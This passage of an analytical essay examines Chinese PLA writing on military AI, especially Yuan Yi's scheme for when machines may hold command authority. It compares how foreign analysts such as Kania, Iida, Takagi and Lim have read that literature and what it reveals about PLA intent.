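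Kania calls the PLA's approach "relatively pragmatic" compared with the American and NATO debate. Chinese writers look for the combination of people and machines that gives an advantage, and are less inclined to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. Yuan's position on the two lower levels fits that description well, but his strategic rule does not, because it would hold even if dropping it brought an advantage.

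Public statements have continued to stress the role of humans. On 31 December 2024, PLA Daily published an article arguing that AI cannot replace commanders. Yuan could accept that without changing his scheme, because a system that shoots down missiles takes over one of a commander's decisions without replacing the commander.

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

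Bessent's version would rule out machine authority in missile defence if being involved means approving each shot, but not if setting the rules beforehand is enough. The Chinese wording is easier to reconcile with Yuan's tactical rule, because an officer who can switch a system off has some control over it even without taking part in a particular launch.

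## How foreign analysts have read Yuan Yi and his colleagues

Most foreign studies that cite Yuan list him in a note, as one of several sources for a statement about the PLA. Iida instead devotes a paragraph to the April 2019 article.

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report for a Washington think-tank, cites Yuan's January 2017 article three times. One citation supports the claim that Chinese strategists saw the victories of AlphaGo, the Google program that beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, as a turning point. The match against Lee prompted high-level seminars in the PLA. Another citation supports the expectation that deep learning will make intelligence analysis much more efficient. The last is for the phrase "external brain", which People's Daily had already used in a headline about Liu Zhong's system in December 2015. Yuan asks in the article's title whether AI will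 command future wars, but none of the three citations gives Yuan's answer.

Kania also calls Yuan "she". A Chinese byline doesn't indicate sex, and both men and women have the name 艺. Kania had talked to PLA academics and may have known Yuan's sex, so "he" would be no safer a choice.

English readers can find Yuan's arguments in Iida's summary and, if the article of 1 December 2020 is his, in Pekingnology's partial translation of it. Readers who want a full translation could check three American sources that translate or summarize Chinese military writing: Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, and the Army's periodical OE Watch.

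### How the main studies were done

Other scholars have examined the literature as a whole. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) surveys a full year of PLA Daily's theory articles. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola 2025) compares Chinese writing with Russian. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim 2026) uses keyword searches of more than eight years of PLA Daily.

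| Study | Material | Method | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kania | Articles, official plans, patents and conversations with PLA academics, up to 2017 | Sets what officers write beside what institutes are developing | Everything written since |
| Iida | Signed articles, mostly of 2017 to early 2020 | Groups them by argument | How common each argument is |
| Takagi | About 370 theory articles, all those of 2023 | Counts subjects and summarizes arguments | Change over time |
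| Puranen and Kukkola | Books, journals and newspapers, January 2014 to October 2024 | Codes passages by theme and distils the themes into "core assumptions" | Dissent within each country |
| Lim | About 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, January 2018 to June 2026 | Counts articles that contain certain combinations of words | Anything an article argues in other words |

The analysts' findings depend partly on their methods. Iida looked for differences and found no consensus on how people and machines should share command. Puranen and Kukkola, who were looking for common ground, identified six Chinese assumptions about AI, including that unmanned weapons will multiply, that AI will reshape command networks and military units, and that war will extend further into the enemy's mind. They conclude that Russian writers give AI a supporting role in command, while Chinese writers expect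 people and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence". They do not cite Yuan, whose rule that AI should only assist in strategic decisions is closer to their account of Russian thinking than of Chinese thinking.

Of the 370 articles in Takagi's sample, 132 dealt with military AI, and 40 of those were about decision-making. Some authors expected AI to take over decisions in three phases. AI would first advise commanders, for example by finding similar wars in history, then write whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally dominate decisions from planning through to combat. Unlike Yuan's scheme, the three phases reserve no decisions for people. Other authors in the sample, however, expected people to remain in charge for the foreseeable future.

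### Articles as signs of intent

Analysts who want to know what the PLA will do have good reasons to read its theorists. Puranen and Kukkola argue that shared ideas about war shape how leaders design strategy and build forces. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees a "decisive doctrinal turn" in the 2020 edition of the NDU's *Science of Military Strategy*, which treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. If Mayer is right, ideas that newspaper contributors debated in 2018 and 2019 had entered a standard textbook within two years.

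Lim also cites a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They found that the PLA was prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support.

But theorists can be a poor guide to what an army does. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian military scholars before 2022 increasingly argued that information and other non-military means could do what armed force used to do. The Russian military kept preparing for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence, and then fought a large conventional war in Ukraine. In China, Iida saw no new units or deployments designed for intelligentized warfare while the newspaper was full of articles about it.

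Analysts can easily attribute the writers' views to the PLA as a whole. Pollpeter and Kerrigan do this in their abstract, where they say that the PLA itself is conceptualizing a battlefield dominated by AI.

The article shows that AMS researchers publicly recommended giving machines command authority in some kinds of defence, but not that any commander accepted the recommendation. That is not enough to treat Yuan's tactical rule as a sign of intent and predict that Chinese air defences will fire without human approval. The procurement requests don't settle the matter either, because a system that proposes targets can still leave the decision to an officer. The recommendation is also not peculiarly Chinese, since Kania points out that air defence and shipborne missile defence are already highly automated.

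The PLA's habits of command make it harder to forecast whether its leaders will adopt Yuan's tactical rule. Kania describes "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which senior officers use modern communications to bypass the levels below them and direct even tactical units. Leaders who distrust their subordinates this much might adopt the rule because they prefer a machine, or they might equally reject it because they refuse to let a machine act without them.

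### Articles as a debate

Iida's survey best supports treating the articles as an open debate that commits nobody. In 2020 the writers had no agreed name for shared command, which some called "human-machine joint decision-making" (人机共同决策) and others "human-machine mixed decisions" (人机混合决定). Iida also cites a PLA Daily article on algorithmic misconceptions, published a week after Yuan's, and two others from 2019 for the warning that AI may cope badly with unexpected situations or be deceived by false information planted by the enemy.

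Some of the disagreement is between people with different jobs. Asano Ryo, a Japanese scholar whom Iida cites, distinguishes keen theorists from more cautious practitioners. Hu Jian, the exercise veteran who complained about academic "garbage", fits the second description. Kania suspected in 2017 that technical specialists and operational commanders would differ too, and that the services might use intelligentization to compete for resources. Some articles may therefore have been written partly to win funding.

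Everyone in the debate thought AI would be important, so the range of disagreement was limited. Iida expected that if the writers came to agree, a more concrete policy would probably follow in a defence white paper or a party congress report. On that view, the articles are an early stage of policy-making and may carry more weight than they seem to, though no single article is binding.

The April 2019 article was a contribution to a debate, so it shows which positions Yuan and the two co-authors thought worth defending, but not how many officers agreed with them. Iida describes the view that people should have the final say at high levels as firmly entrenched, so Yuan's strategic rule was probably common. Iida does not indicate how common the tactical rule was.

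### Articles as what the institution permits

Lim treats PLA Daily as evidence of what the PLA has authorized for print and leaves aside what officers really think. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim takes these statements as a commitment that the PLA has kept repeating while its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

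Most of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. If assertions of human authority had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 117 in 2025, so growth in coverage accounts for two thirds of the rise. Articles on AI and command roughly tripled, and growth at that rate would have produced about 135 assertions. The newspaper therefore prints the message much more often than before, but in only a slightly larger share of its articles on AI and command.

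Lim also says that PLA Daily always insists on the human commander when it discusses who holds command authority. Yuan's April 2019 article there is at least a partial exception because of its tactical rule. Li Minghai's forecast that AI will make strategic decisions alone, also printed in PLA Daily, is a clearer one. A keyword count could easily classify Yuan's article as affirming human authority, because it keeps the final strategic decision for people, and miss the tactical rule.

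The newspaper printed both Li and Yuan, but it cannot have endorsed both on strategic decisions. Yuan and the co-authors probably didn't need the strategic rule to get their article past an editor, because the same newspaper had published Li's more radical forecast three months earlier. That is some evidence that they meant the rule sincerely. It doesn't show that an editor would accept either article now.

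Lim's approach is most useful for finding gaps in the literature. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff, which left the commission with two of its usual seven members. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to send up false reports, and that those reports will distort the output of any AI system that depends on them. Well over a hundred articles discuss AI alongside data integrity, but Lim found none that makes this connection. Their authors may not see the problem, or may see it but be unable to publish it. Lim accepts that open sources cannot show which explanation is right.

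Iida's summary does not discuss whether commanders can trust their own side's reports, but that is not evidence that Yuan never thought about it.

### Do Chinese writers overrate AI?

Kania wrote in 2017 that the PLA tended towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI, but noted that some Chinese authors called for a cooler view. According to Takagi, American experts go further and say that Chinese theorists overestimate AI and autonomous systems and overlook their inherent weaknesses.

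Takagi rejects the second half of the charge. The 2023 articles discuss weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes and crises that move faster than politicians can. Some go into technical detail, explaining that machine learning often needs labelled data, whereas reconnaissance data and intercepted messages arrive unlabelled and mixed with the enemy's deceptions. They also warn that a language model may give random answers on military subjects outside its training data. Takagi concludes that the PLA is betting on AI even though it knows the dangers and knows that it may be overestimating the technology.

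The bet rests on a belief that larger models may acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, and that AI will then bring new forms of war. Takagi connects this with a Chinese saying that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them. Yuan had co-written an article on war design in June 2019. Takagi retells the story of London's horse manure, which stopped being a problem once cars replaced horses, to show how old problems can vanish. This is a weak argument for military AI, because one could use it to dismiss any objection to any new technology.

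Takagi's answer shows that warnings appear in the newspaper, but the officers who write them may not be the ones who write the forecasts. A better test is whether the same author writes both, and Yuan does, at least in part. The April 2019 article makes exceptions to machine authority, and the article of 8 December 2020 rejects thinking only in terms of technology. However, none of the exceptions in Iida's summary expressly covers an enemy who deceives the machine.

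AI has improved so much since 2017 that it no longer seems far-fetched to expect machines to analyse and plan well. The part of the criticism that has held up better is that war differs from Go, where AlphaGo could see the whole board and both players had to follow the rules. Kania reports that Chinese researchers already recognized how hard it is to collect enough data on their own forces, and that data on an opponent's forces are even harder to get.
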